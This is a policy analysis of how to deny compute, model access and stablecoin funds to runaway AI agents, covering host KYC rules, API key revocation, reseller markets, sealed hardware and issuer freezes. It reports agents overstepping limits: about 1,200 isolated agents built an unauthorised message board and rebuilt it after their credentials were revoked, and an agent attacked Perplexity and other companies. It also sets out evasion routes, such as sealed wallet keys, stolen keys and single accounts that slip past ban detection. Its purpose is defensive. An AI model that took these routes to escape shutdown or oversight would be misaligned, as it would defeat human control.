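An earlier rule also brought KYC into export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and Macau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that applicants must describe how the recipient's KYC procedures will prevent unauthorised remote access and list the intended remote users in certain countries. The United States has therefore adopted parts of Egan and Heim's proposal as conditions on chip exports, but it still has no general KYC scheme for the customers of compute providers.

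### How a self-funding agent would fare under both rules

The table shows how both rules would apply to several kinds of customer if the 2024 proposal were in force and the host were American.

| Customer | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| American owner renting a small server for an agent | Exempt once the host has established nationality | Does not apply |
| American owner renting eight H100s to run a downloaded model | Exempt in the same way | About 1% of the threshold |
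| Foreign owner renting a small server for an agent | Identity check before the account opens | Does not apply |
| Agent applying with no person or company behind it | No customer to verify | Does not apply |
| Agent buying inference by the request | Probably not covered | Does not apply |
| Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s abroad | Identity check, and a report if it trains a large model | Chips need a licence |

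The November rule hardly affects self-funding agents. Renting 760 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1,500 an hour. By Hodge's estimate, the total that agents spend through x402 in a month would pay for three to seven hours of that rental.

The 2024 proposal would reach more of them, because it has no minimum size. Its main gap is that it exempts domestic customers. An American who installed a copy of Automaton and rented its first server would be exempt, even after losing control of the agent. The proposal probably doesn't cover inference either, because the buyer of a model's outputs can't run other software on the machine. It applies to accounts, which it defines as formal business relationships with recorded transactions. It's unclear whether buying a server through x402, by web request and with no sign-up, would count as an account.

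The proposal defines a customer as an individual or an organisation, and an individual as a natural person, so an agent is neither. If an agent without an owner applied honestly in its own name, the host could not form a reasonable belief about who the customer was, and would presumably have to refuse. The agent would have to lie or find a person or company willing to be its customer of record.

An identity check can be useful even when it lets an agent through. Suppose an owner signs up truthfully, loses control of the agent a year later and stops reading email. The host and the police know whom to call, and if the owner can't be found, the host has good reason to suspend the server. For agents with owners, this is probably a more realistic benefit of identity checks than keeping the agents out. It also depends on the check covering Americans.

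### The hosting industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small or medium-sized cloud providers, web hosts and other internet companies, asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal defined the service it covered so vaguely that blogging platforms and cloud storage could be included, and that providers had no clear guidance on how much checking would satisfy the department.

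It also pointed out that a host cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so hosts would collect personal information from Americans even though the rule exempts them. This is a serious privacy objection, because every host would hold records worth stealing. The proposal would require hosts to restrict access to the records and protect them, for example with encryption, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. However, checking everyone would make it easier to stop agents, because it would help to close the domestic gap.

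The department had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days and spent $500 to $4,500 on a KYC review. The bank figures are a poor guide to an ordinary server rental. Banks open personal accounts much faster, so the survey must describe more complicated customers. But even $39 matters for the cheapest servers. A host that rents one out for $5 a week would need nearly eight weeks of rent to recover it, before any other expense. According to DWT, the department believed that many providers already took many of these steps, which would reduce their additional cost.

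A cheaper rule could require checks only for customers who rent powerful chips, or only for those who prepay with crypto. The first would miss an agent that runs on a small server and buys its inference elsewhere. The second would catch that agent at hosts that follow the rule, but it would also subject lawful customers who prefer to pay that way to checks.

The coalition also expected customers to leave American providers for foreign ones. Agents could switch more easily than most customers, since they have no office or staff to retrain and small servers are much the same everywhere. Hosts that knowingly serve criminals would not apply the checks. Egan and Heim's answer was international alignment, which is more plausible for large clusters of advanced chips because relatively few companies can supply them. For small servers, it would require agreement among a very large number of hosts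 in many countries.

### Evidence that identity checks reduce abuse

The coalition's broadest objection was that the department had shown no evidence that identity checks would work. It said no reliable data existed on which hosting services criminals used, how much harm resulted, or how much the checks would reduce that harm. It quoted a September 2023 report by the president's advisory committee on security and telecommunications, which concluded that the planned checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious foreign actors.

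That was a judgement by experts, including people from the affected industry, and was not based on an experiment. It was also about determined foreign hackers, who may be better than an agent at getting around checks. The department had no measurements to support its position either. Neither party reported how often hosts' checks accept a false identity, which would be the most useful figure.

Identity checks on domain names offer a rough comparison. In December 2009, the registry for China's .cn addresses began to require identity papers and business documents from people registering them. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (He Liu et al., 2011) found that spammers largely stopped registering new .cn names and moved to other endings, especially Russia's .ru. Spammers do not much care what their addresses end in, so this is close to the worst case for displacement. An agent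 that runs on a small server could switch providers with similar ease, but one that needs a machine full of advanced chips has fewer alternatives.

The weakest identity checks do little to stop fake accounts. In January 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a group in South Africa had created more than 130,000 accounts at several cloud services. The group mined cryptocurrency using free trials and services it did not pay for. It opened the accounts with scripts that were simple by today's standards, at up to three to five a minute on one service. A host that asks only for contact details and proof of being human is therefore unlikely to keep an agent out. The case is weak evidence about document checks, which the group did not generally face. Companies that sell access to models also have trouble with fake accounts.

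The only direct evidence about AI agents comes from RepliBench, which found that identity checks were an obstacle but tested models much weaker than today's. Requiring customers to show their face or attend in person might stay effective longer than requiring an uploaded document, but it would cost more and turn away more honest customers.

### Whether paying for compute is easy to stop

AI safety researchers have argued online about how hard it would be to deny compute to agents that had escaped human control. One side held that it's hard to stop an agent from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute. An agent that used more compute would do more, which would make it easier to detect and shut down.

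The other side replied that powerful chips have many owners around the world, and that a great many of those owners would have to cooperate. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. One participant said they had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. This is a single report, but it is direct evidence that the gap existed for expensive hardware as well as small servers.

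The two sides were partly answering different questions. Those who thought agents would be hard to eliminate accepted that the world could keep them away from most chips, and that this would become easier as manufacturers handled new chips more carefully. They doubted that anyone could cut agents off completely. Incomplete checks may be enough to keep independent agents small, but they are not enough if even one surviving agent is unacceptable.

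A host is more likely to notice an agent that runs a large model. The participants discussed a model that would take up 5 terabytes even after compression. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the agent would need at least eight such machines. At $2 an hour per chip, the rent would be about $21,500 a week, more than Hodge's estimate of what all agents spend through x402 in a month. Such an agent would stand out at a small host, though its 64 chips would be less than a tenth of the November threshold. An agent with a small model may need only one chip, which would give the host little reason to notice it.

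This suggests that hosts' identity checks are more useful against capable agents than against weak ones, at least while capable models remain large. This difference shrinks as smaller models improve.

### Peer-to-peer compute markets

Peer-to-peer compute markets rent out machines ranging from home gaming computers to racks of chips in data centres. Each owner lists a machine and a price. A customer deposits payment, often in the market's own token, and the market's software assigns the job to a machine. The job runs isolated from the owner's files, and the owner is paid as the work proceeds. Some markets are run by a company and have accounts, while in others a smart contract handles the payments and a customer may need only a wallet.

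The 2024 proposal would formally apply to these markets, because its definition of a provider covers any American who offers computing on which customers can run their own software. A student renting out a gaming computer would need a written customer identification program and would have to certify it to the Commerce Department every year. Hardly anyone would comply, and the department could not inspect everyone who didn't. A practical rule would have to put the duty on whoever operates the market.

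Peer-to-peer markets have drawbacks for an agent too. Owners can withdraw their machines at any time, and most home computers cannot run a large model. Allen and colleagues note that mainstream AI developers have not really adopted decentralised infrastructure, and that its supporters have mostly shown that it can work rather than rigorously comparing its cost with that of centralised services. The owner of an ordinary computer can also read anything on it, including the secret key of an agent's wallet, so an agent that rents from an anonymous owner may have all its money stolen.

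### Programs sealed inside protected hardware

Some processors deal with that problem by running a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which encrypts the program's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change it. The program can create a wallet key inside the sealed area and never reveal it. Banks, hospitals and other businesses use the same technology to process confidential data on rented machines. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing also helps to build nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum.

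If a self-funding agent's wallet key were sealed, a developer who had no copy could not empty the wallet, and a host that suspended the server could not recover the key from its disk. If the developer had also left no way to update the program, nobody could give the agent new instructions.

Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency, though they treat how realistic the danger is as an open question. Their description of trusted computers helps show what such an agent would need: integrity, meaning that nobody can tamper with its program; confidentiality, meaning that nobody can read its secrets; and availability, meaning that nobody can take it offline.

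Protected hardware offers the first two, with some weaknesses, but it cannot keep a machine switched on. Blockchains offer availability because all their computers run the same programs, but it would be extremely expensive for thousands of computers to repeat every calculation of a large AI model. An agent can keep its money, and perhaps some rules for spending it, on a blockchain, but its model has to run elsewhere. Such an agent is therefore not unstoppable unless it can move to new machines faster than people switch off the old ones.

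The simplest remedy is for the machine's owner to end the job or unplug the computer. The owner can do this even when a program is sealed, but can't see what the program is, and so has to rely on complaints, network traffic or a tip from an investigator to know which ones to stop. An owner could refuse all sealed programs, but this would turn away the businesses that use them for good reasons.

A server owner with technical skill might also get past the hardware protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that they could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine. An agent that rents from strangers cannot rule out such an attack, so its wallet may be less secure than it appears.

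If the owner will not act or cannot be reached, a data centre that houses the machine can disconnect its power or network. This could also stop other customers' work on the same machine. For a home computer, the nearest equivalent is the internet provider, which would probably have to cut off the whole household.

The operators of a peer-to-peer market could remove a machine from the listings or refuse to assign jobs paid for from a particular wallet. Their power depends on how decentralised the market is, and Allen and colleagues observe that many crypto projects are "decentralized in name only". If a company runs the website, matches customers with machines or can change the smart contract, a court can give that company an order. If nobody does any of these things, each machine's owner has to decide separately, and an agent turned away by one can try another.

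The chip maker gives each protected processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate confirming that the key is genuine. The processor can then sign a statement about which program it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check that the program is sealed and unaltered. An agent moving to a new machine would need this check before handing over its wallet key, as proof that the machine will keep the key secret. The chip maker could make a processor fail the check by withdrawing its certificate.

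Withdrawing a processor's certificate would not stop a program that was already running, or affect an agent willing to run on ordinary hardware. It is also a crude measure, because chip makers certify processors and their low-level software, normally withdraw certificates over security flaws, and have no list of what customers run. To act against one agent, the maker would first need to learn which processor it was using, probably from the machine's owner or the market. By then the owner could turn the machine off, so the maker's help would matter mainly for stopping the agent from moving its key elsewhere.

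## Revoking API keys and model accounts

An agent that rents its model can lose access to it within seconds, because the model runs on the seller's machines and the seller can refuse the next request. Whoever revokes the key has to know which key the agent is using, but doesn't have to find the agent's server or wallet. In most recorded cases, identifying the key took much longer than revoking it.

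### From issuing a key to revoking it

A customer opens an account with a model company, adds a way to pay and generates one or more keys. The agent's software sends a key with every request. The company looks up the account, runs the model and counts the tokens, which are small chunks of text, in the input and output. It deducts the price from a prepaid balance or adds it to a bill. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) compares a key to a credit card number, since anyone who holds it can spend on the account. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers don't limit how many tokens an account can use, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work.

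The account holder or the company revokes a key by marking it invalid, and the company then refuses any request that uses it. The agent's program may still be running on its server, but it gets an error message instead of the model's next output. It can no longer decide what to do unless it has access to another model.

Revoking one key may not be enough, because an account can have many. According to Unit 42, attackers who take over a developer's account create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts. The model provider then has to suspend the whole account until the developer regains control.

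Who can revoke a key depends on who opened the account. An owner who opened it can revoke the key from any browser, even after losing the password to the agent's server. If the agent opened the account itself and pays from its own wallet, only the model provider can revoke the key. An agent that buys inference through x402 may have no key to revoke.

None of this affects an agent running downloaded weights, which sends the model's developer no requests to refuse.

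Unit 42 recommends keys that expire quickly as a protection against theft, but they would also help with lost agents, because an agent would stop when nobody renewed its access. This fails if the agent can renew the key itself.

### Resellers between the agent and the model company

Many customers don't buy inference directly from the model's developer. Some use authorised sellers such as Amazon Bedrock, but there is also an unauthorised trade, much of it in stolen access. Unit 42 has investigated cases of this itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is a separate first-hand account, which describes incidents handled by Google's security business Mandiant. David's report and Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) both draw on Google's account.

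Both investigations describe much the same business, in which a reseller collects a pool of keys and sells access to customers, often through its own system of credits. When a customer sends a request, the reseller's software forwards it using a key from the pool and records the usage. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers", although they are unrelated to cryptocurrency mixers. Google also found that some criminals specialise in stealing access and others in selling it.

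The low price of stolen access could attract an agent that barely covers its costs. One service that Google believes runs on stolen keys charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while running a model round the clock at a dollar an hour would cost about $730 a month. However, Unit 42 warns that resellers may secretly substitute weaker models or search customers' requests for valuable data, which for an agent could include the secret key to its wallet.

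Each party sees a different part of the arrangement.

| Party | What it can see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The agent's payments and requests | The agent's own access |
| Owner of a stolen key | The charges, and the requests if it logs them | The stolen key |
| Model company or cloud service | The requests, and the account they are billed to | The stolen key or the victim's account |
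| Host of the agent's server | Connections to the reseller | The server |

The owner of a stolen key may not be able to see what it is being used for. Krebs on Security (2024) described an investigation by the security company Permiso into several organisations whose AWS accounts had been misused. None had turned on full logging, so they could see that somebody was using a model but not the prompts or answers, which the default logs left out.

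Only the reseller can cut off one agent without affecting anybody else. A lawful reseller can do this when a court or the model company asks, but a criminal one has no reason to cooperate. If the model company revokes the stolen key that carried the agent's last request, the reseller can send the next request with a different key, and the agent's access may continue without interruption. Stopping the agent would then require finding most of the reseller's stolen keys or shutting down the reseller.

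### Thieves are fast and owners are slow

Nobody has published figures on how long a model company takes to notice a runaway agent that pays for its own compute. The closest evidence is about stolen API keys.

Thieves now use stolen keys almost immediately. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a security researcher describes placing decoy AWS keys on a group of servers. Over six days, six machines took 53 of them and tried each one on Bedrock within ten seconds of stealing it. Unit 42 has seen a reseller use real exposed credentials within minutes, and charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone contained the theft. According to David's account of the Google report, one thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second.

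METR (2026) reports that an intruder used a stolen API key for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. In March, one of METR's researchers was running agents on a personal AWS server, which held a key to the organisation's general account for public models. The researcher had built the web app that controlled the agents largely with AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The intruder got the key by asking one of the agents for it.

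METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner:

- Its ordinary work involves very heavy use of models, so large volumes and odd error messages looked normal.
- Its dashboard did not show all users the requests that had been refused for exceeding usage limits.
- The model developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to cause alarm, and it offered no way to cap spending on that kind of key.

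METR eventually realised that the extra use didn't come from any of its tests, traced it to the researcher's server and replaced the keys there. It then alerted the developer, which suggests that the developer either hadn't noticed the theft or hadn't found the activity unusual for a customer like METR.

At a dollar an hour, $600,000 would have kept about 1,190 agents running for those three weeks. It also exceeds four years of agents' total spending through x402, even on Hodge's higher estimate. The credits are valued at list price, so the thief probably earned far less from them, but a single stolen key can evidently supply more compute than all known paying agents buy.

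Delayed billing makes theft harder to spot even for customers who do pay. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, until thieves used its keys to run up $14,000 in one day. AWS's billing data can be up to 24 hours late, and its budget controls rely on that data, so a spending limit may take effect after the money is spent. AWS's activity log records each request within minutes, so an alert based on the log would have worked much sooner than one based on cost.

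The delay also matters when nothing has been stolen from the agent. An owner who sets a $50 daily budget and assumes that AWS will stop the agent there may find that the agent has spent far more by the time the limit applies.

Model companies sometimes notice suspicious activity before their customers do. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an AI provider warned the software company Comet about unusual activity involving Comet's platform for testing AI applications. An intruder had obtained 29 keys. Google also says it detects leaked keys and blocks them from its Gemini models (Tech Newsday, *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*). These measures don't catch everything. In February 2026, a small company in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month received a Gemini bill of about $82,000 for roughly two days (Tech Newsday,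 *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team*, 2026).

Many owners leave exposed keys working for months or years. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) looked for working keys and other credentials on public web pages. According to The Register's *Security boffins harvest bumper crop of API keys from web*, the researchers scanned 10 million websites and found 1,748 valid credentials, which had been exposed for an average of 12 months. After the researchers notified the affected organisations, the number still exposed fell by half within two weeks.

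GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted credentials of every kind, so the share for model keys could differ. GitGuardian says teams put off replacing keys for fear of an outage, which is plausible because replacing a key can break any software that depends on it.

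In May 2026, the developers of the AI tool LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a key. They removed the file but did not revoke the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October, an attacker used the key to begin a break-in that ended with a malicious version of LiteLLM reaching its users. Within about four and a half hours of publishing that version, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models the logins gave access to.

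These cases probably make detection look easier than it would be for a self-funding agent. The victim of a theft eventually sees an unexpected bill or slower service and complains, but an agent that pays for its own inference has no such victim, and its bills match its use. The model company would have to recognise the agent from its requests or hear about it from someone else.

### The attempt on Perplexity

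The attack on Perplexity shows how easily software can keep looking for a usable key. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker created a few disposable accounts in late October 2026 and quietly probed the company's systems. On 2 November the agent began probing much more heavily, sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It also guessed the locations of more than 3,300 files that might have contained passwords or keys. It opened no private file, and the probing stopped within a week.

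The attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 internet addresses to avoid being blocked. Banning those accounts one at a time would have achieved little. Perplexity's defences worked because its systems checked where each request led and whether the account was allowed to make it, so switching to a new account didn't help the attacker. Perplexity's agent platform detected the probing in the logs and alerted the security team.

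A person set the agent's goals, but the agent did much of the work by itself. In one campaign, a single copy of the agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours. According to the records, the agent marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, then returned to 19 of them in later tasks to try something new. An agent needs only inference to persist like this, which a person would find tedious.

The same operation had more success elsewhere. At one company, the agent found a customer's access credential in the code's version history and used it to take control of the customer's workspace. Someone had deleted the credential from the current version, but as at LiteLLM, removing the visible copy had not revoked access.

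METR experienced a similar campaign in May, when attackers used agents to search its systems for weaknesses, possibly to gain access to leading models. They apparently obtained no private data, but METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated.

### How long a ban lasts

A determined customer may be able to return after being banned. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train their own models. One network of resellers had run more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, mixing this traffic with ordinary customers' requests, and when Anthropic banned one account, another could replace it.

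These were companies with staff and money, and they needed a huge number of answers. A lone agent would have fewer resources, but it would also need only one working account. The bans did make access more expensive, and Anthropic could detect patterns across thousands of accounts. An agent that opened one new account every few months would be much harder to detect this way.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer keys to reach Microsoft's AI service, altered what the models could produce and sold access to other people, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft revoked the access it had identified and also sued in December 2024. A court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said the seizure had disrupted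 the group and led members to blame one another.

The lawsuit reached people who could have started again if only their keys had been revoked. But it took months of work against a single group, and it didn't end the trade, since by November 2026 Google was describing specialised suppliers and resellers. A lawsuit could be similarly useful when an agent has a known owner or a commercial reseller, but not when nobody is behind the agent, because there is no one to sue.

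In a case at OpenAI, agents lost their credentials but evidently kept access to their model. METR investigated the case on site for six days and published its findings in August 2026. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. After their credentials were revoked, the agents rebuilt the board within two days.

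Revoking only the credential that an agent has misused can fail if the agent is still running. In this case, losing one tool left the agents free to look for another. If OpenAI had cut off the model itself, nothing would have remained to rebuild the board. The case is therefore not evidence that revocation doesn't work on capable agents, though it is sometimes taken that way.

### Identity verification

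Some model companies verify customers' identities before giving them access to certain models. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to pass an identity check before using some of its advanced models through the API. A person must present a government identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

The 90-day limit is the most useful part for preventing repeated accounts. Someone who wanted 24,000 verified accounts at once would need 24,000 people's documents, and a banned customer can't return immediately with just a new email address. As with checks on rented servers, the company also learns whom to contact if an agent gets out of control. A company's own policy can cover domestic customers too, whereas the 2024 proposal for American hosts covered only foreign ones.

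Verification is less effective against an agent that needs only one account, because the agent has to find only one person willing to lend a document. Verification also doesn't prevent the use of stolen keys, because the account belongs to a verified customer. A thief with METR's key would have benefited from whatever checks METR had already passed. Resellers create a similar problem unless they verify their own customers.

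### Wrongful bans

A model company that bans accounts on suspicion will also ban honest customers, possibly far more of them than runaway agents. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million accounts belong to runaway agents, and its detection system flags 90% of those and only one in a thousand honest accounts. The system would flag 90 agents and about 10,000 honest customers, so more than 99% of automatic bans would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the problem remains whenever runaway agents are rare.

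Honest customers are most at risk when their use looks strange. METR, for example, routinely runs agents at large scale on tasks that look dangerous. A small business that has built its product on one model could lose service, and perhaps its own customers, while it waits for an appeal. Companies that fear this may sensibly keep a second supplier ready, but that means more software can survive the loss of a key.

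Instead of banning an account for suspicious use, a company could slow it down, limit its spending or ask the owner to verify their identity within a day. The identity check would be a nuisance for most honest customers, but an agent without an owner might be unable to complete it. The delay gives a dangerous agent more time, so immediate suspension still makes sense when the company has strong evidence of harm. If an agent seems merely to have lost its owner, waiting a day would usually do little harm.

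### As downloadable models catch up

Revocation matters less if an agent can replace a rented model with a downloadable one of similar ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best downloadable models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated that the average gap was about three months. In late 2026 the best downloadable models are still some months behind.

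If an agent can switch to the best downloadable model, revocation takes away roughly as much ability as AI gained over the length of the gap. Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% on Palisade's self-copying test in less than a year, an average of at least six percentage points a month. At six points a month, a 12-month gap is worth about 72 points, a six-month gap about 36 and a three-month gap about 18. If the gap is now three to six months, revocation takes away a quarter to a half as much ability as it did when the gap was a year.

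The estimate may exaggerate the weakening. Progress is uneven, so a downloadable model that matches a closed one on short tests may do worse on tasks lasting weeks. The estimate also assumes that the agent can switch models and adapt its software to the new model's behavior without help.

Switching to a downloadable model may not be expensive. Renting a machine to run a small model would roughly double what the agent pays for inference, though few agents could afford the machines a very large model needs. The agent could instead buy inference from any company with suitable machines, since the weights are downloadable. The developer of a closed model and its cloud partners can together cut off all authorised access to it, but each seller of a downloadable model has its own accounts and keys, so a ban by one doesn't apply at the others.

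Revocation is useful for keeping agents off the most powerful models as long as closed models stay ahead of downloadable ones. But once any downloadable model is good enough for an agent to keep itself running, revocation can't prevent that, however far ahead closed models are.

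## Freezes by stablecoin issuers

An agent that runs downloaded weights has no API key to revoke, but it still has to pay for its machine. If it keeps its money in stablecoins, the issuer can stop the payments without knowing where the machine is or which model it runs. The two most important issuers are Tether, whose USDT is the largest stablecoin, and Circle, whose USDC is the one agents mostly use. The two tokens make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation, according to *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026).

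### How a freeze works

A stablecoin runs on a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. The contracts for USDT and USDC also contain a blacklist that only the issuer controls, as Daodu (2026) explains in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*.

A freeze starts when a court, a police force, a sanctions authority or the victim of a theft sends the issuer an address. The issuer's staff check the request and decide whether to act. Someone with an authorised key then signs and submits a transaction that adds the address to the blacklist. Once the blockchain records that transaction, the token's contract rejects every transfer from the address.

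The agent would still see its balance, and its secret key would still work, but its payments in the frozen token would fail. If that token were USDC, x402 payments in it would fail too, because they are ordinary token transfers that a facilitator submits. The freeze affects only that issuer's token, so the address could still send ether or another company's stablecoin. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) points out that a frozen address can still receive USDT. Customers who kept paying the agent in USDT at that address would therefore add to a balance it could not spend.

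The blacklist contains addresses, not people, and each blockchain has its own copy of the contract, so freezing one holder's money may take many transactions. After thieves robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026, Circle froze USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains, according to *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026).

An issuer does not usually know who holds its tokens. It checks the customers who buy tokens from it or redeem them, but an agent typically gets its tokens from somebody else. CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* notes that USDC's terms do not oblige Circle to trace where a user's balance came from. Someone outside the issuer therefore has to find the agent's address and report it.

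### What Tether and Circle will act on

| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can obtain a freeze | Courts, sanctions authorities, and police without a court order | Courts and authorities that can legally compel one |
| Approvals needed | Two signatures on Tron, one of the main blockchains for USDT | Apparently unpublished |
| Can it destroy and reissue tokens? | Yes | It has told a court that it cannot |

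Tether's terms allow it to freeze tokens when the law requires it or when Tether "deems it prudent", according to *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026). Tether works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries. The law firm EMM Legal reports in *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* that Tether often acts on these agencies' requests early in an investigation. Weeks and Kharif note that critics find Tether's decisions inconsistent because it has let some suspect tokens move freely and held others indefinitely.

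Circle set out a much narrower policy in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026). It said it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to, and argued that this protects holders from arbitrary or political interference. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described the policy slightly more broadly at a press conference in Seoul, where he said Circle would act on a court order or at the direction of law enforcement, according to Gizmodo. The USDC terms are broader still and, according to CryptoSlate, let Circle block addresses that it decides "in its sole discretion" may be tied to illegal activity. Circle could therefore freeze USDC more readily without changing its terms.

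The companies also differ in what they can do after a freeze. Tether can destroy the tokens at a frozen address and issue the same number to someone else, usually the police or a victim. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reports that Tether has reissued $1.1 billion this way.

Circle's position led to a criminal complaint in Wisconsin. In August 2025, a court there ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a fraudster had taken from a local man, and Circle did so immediately. In December, a judge ordered it to cancel those tokens and send new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle said it could not do this, though a tracing expert told ICIJ that it could simply update the code. Prosecutors charged Circle with disobeying the order, and Circle asked the court to dismiss the charge, partly on the ground that the court had lacked jurisdiction to issue the order. Circle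 also told the court that, under a recent general agreement with federal prosecutors, it could freeze some tokens permanently and compensate victims, which would have much the same effect as the judge's order.

New York prosecutors suspect Circle of a financial motive, because it earns interest on the assets backing frozen tokens. That motive explains a reluctance to return stolen money better than a reluctance to freeze it, since Circle earns the same interest whether or not the tokens are frozen.

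For an owner who has lost control of an agent, reissuing matters nearly as much as freezing. Tether might return the money to an owner who can prove it was theirs, which gives the owner a reason to report the wallet. With USDC, the owner could probably stop the agent from spending the money but might wait a long time to recover it.

### The GENIUS Act and the European rules

The GENIUS Act, which became law in the United States in July 2025, lets approved issuers issue stablecoins there only if they have the technology to carry out a "lawful order" to seize, freeze, burn or block the transfer of their tokens, and comply with such orders. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to review or appeal. The Act also subjects issuers to the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, and requires procedures for blocking illegal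 transactions. Exchanges may offer Americans a stablecoin from a foreign issuer, such as Tether, which has its headquarters in El Salvador, only if the issuer can comply with lawful orders and does so.

The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main rule on 21 October 2026. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) says the rule covers areas including reserves, redemption, custody and audits. The rule leaves money laundering and sanctions, the parts most relevant to freezes, to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

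The Act will make it harder for an issuer to argue that it cannot burn tokens, but it may not settle cases like Wisconsin's because its definition refers to orders under federal law. It also sets no deadline for a freeze and does not require issuers to act on informal police requests. Circle has asked for a safe harbour, which would legally protect issuers that freeze money quickly in response to illicit activity. Without one, a company that freezes the wrong wallet on its own initiative risks a lawsuit from the holder.

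The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. It requires issuers to obtain authorisation and redeem tokens at face value but, unlike the GENIUS Act, does not generally require them to build a freeze function. In Europe, the obligation to freeze tokens comes mainly from sanctions law and court orders. Circle issues USDC under both EU and US law. Tether did not seek authorisation for USDT, and several large exchanges stopped offering it to European customers.

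A runaway agent may not fit either system well. If it has stolen money or belongs to someone under sanctions, the authorities can seek a freeze in the usual way. If it merely keeps paying its server bill after its owner has lost the password, it may have broken no law. The owner could ask a court to protect their property, but if the owner has died or disappeared, there might be nobody with an obvious right to ask. Tether could still freeze the agent's funds if it thought that prudent, but Circle, under its stated policy, would wait for an order, and there might be no authority with grounds to issue one.

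### Drift and Binance

Two large thefts in 2026 show how much a freeze depends on the issuer's willingness to act. On 1 April, hackers took more than $295 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Fortune (2026) reports that they converted the stolen tokens into USDC before moving them to another blockchain. BlockEden.xyz (2026) quotes the investigator ZachXBT as saying that the transfers went through Circle's own service for hours during the American working day. Circle froze nothing, saying that it needed a legal order. The hackers kept about $230 million, and DL News (2026) reports that smaller companies froze the rest. A former Drift trader has brought a class action against Circle.

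There are other cases like Drift. Gizmodo reports that ZachXBT criticised Circle over several thefts since 2022 with combined losses of more than $420 million. A Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ of more than a dozen cases in which Circle either refused a police request or received a court order after the money had gone.

On 29 October, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. This time Tether and Circle both acted quickly, at the request of Binance and the US government. Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on figures from TRM Labs. Weeks and Kharif give a larger figure for Tether, more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes, perhaps because they count from a different moment or include more addresses.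 Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) puts the two companies' total at more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm.

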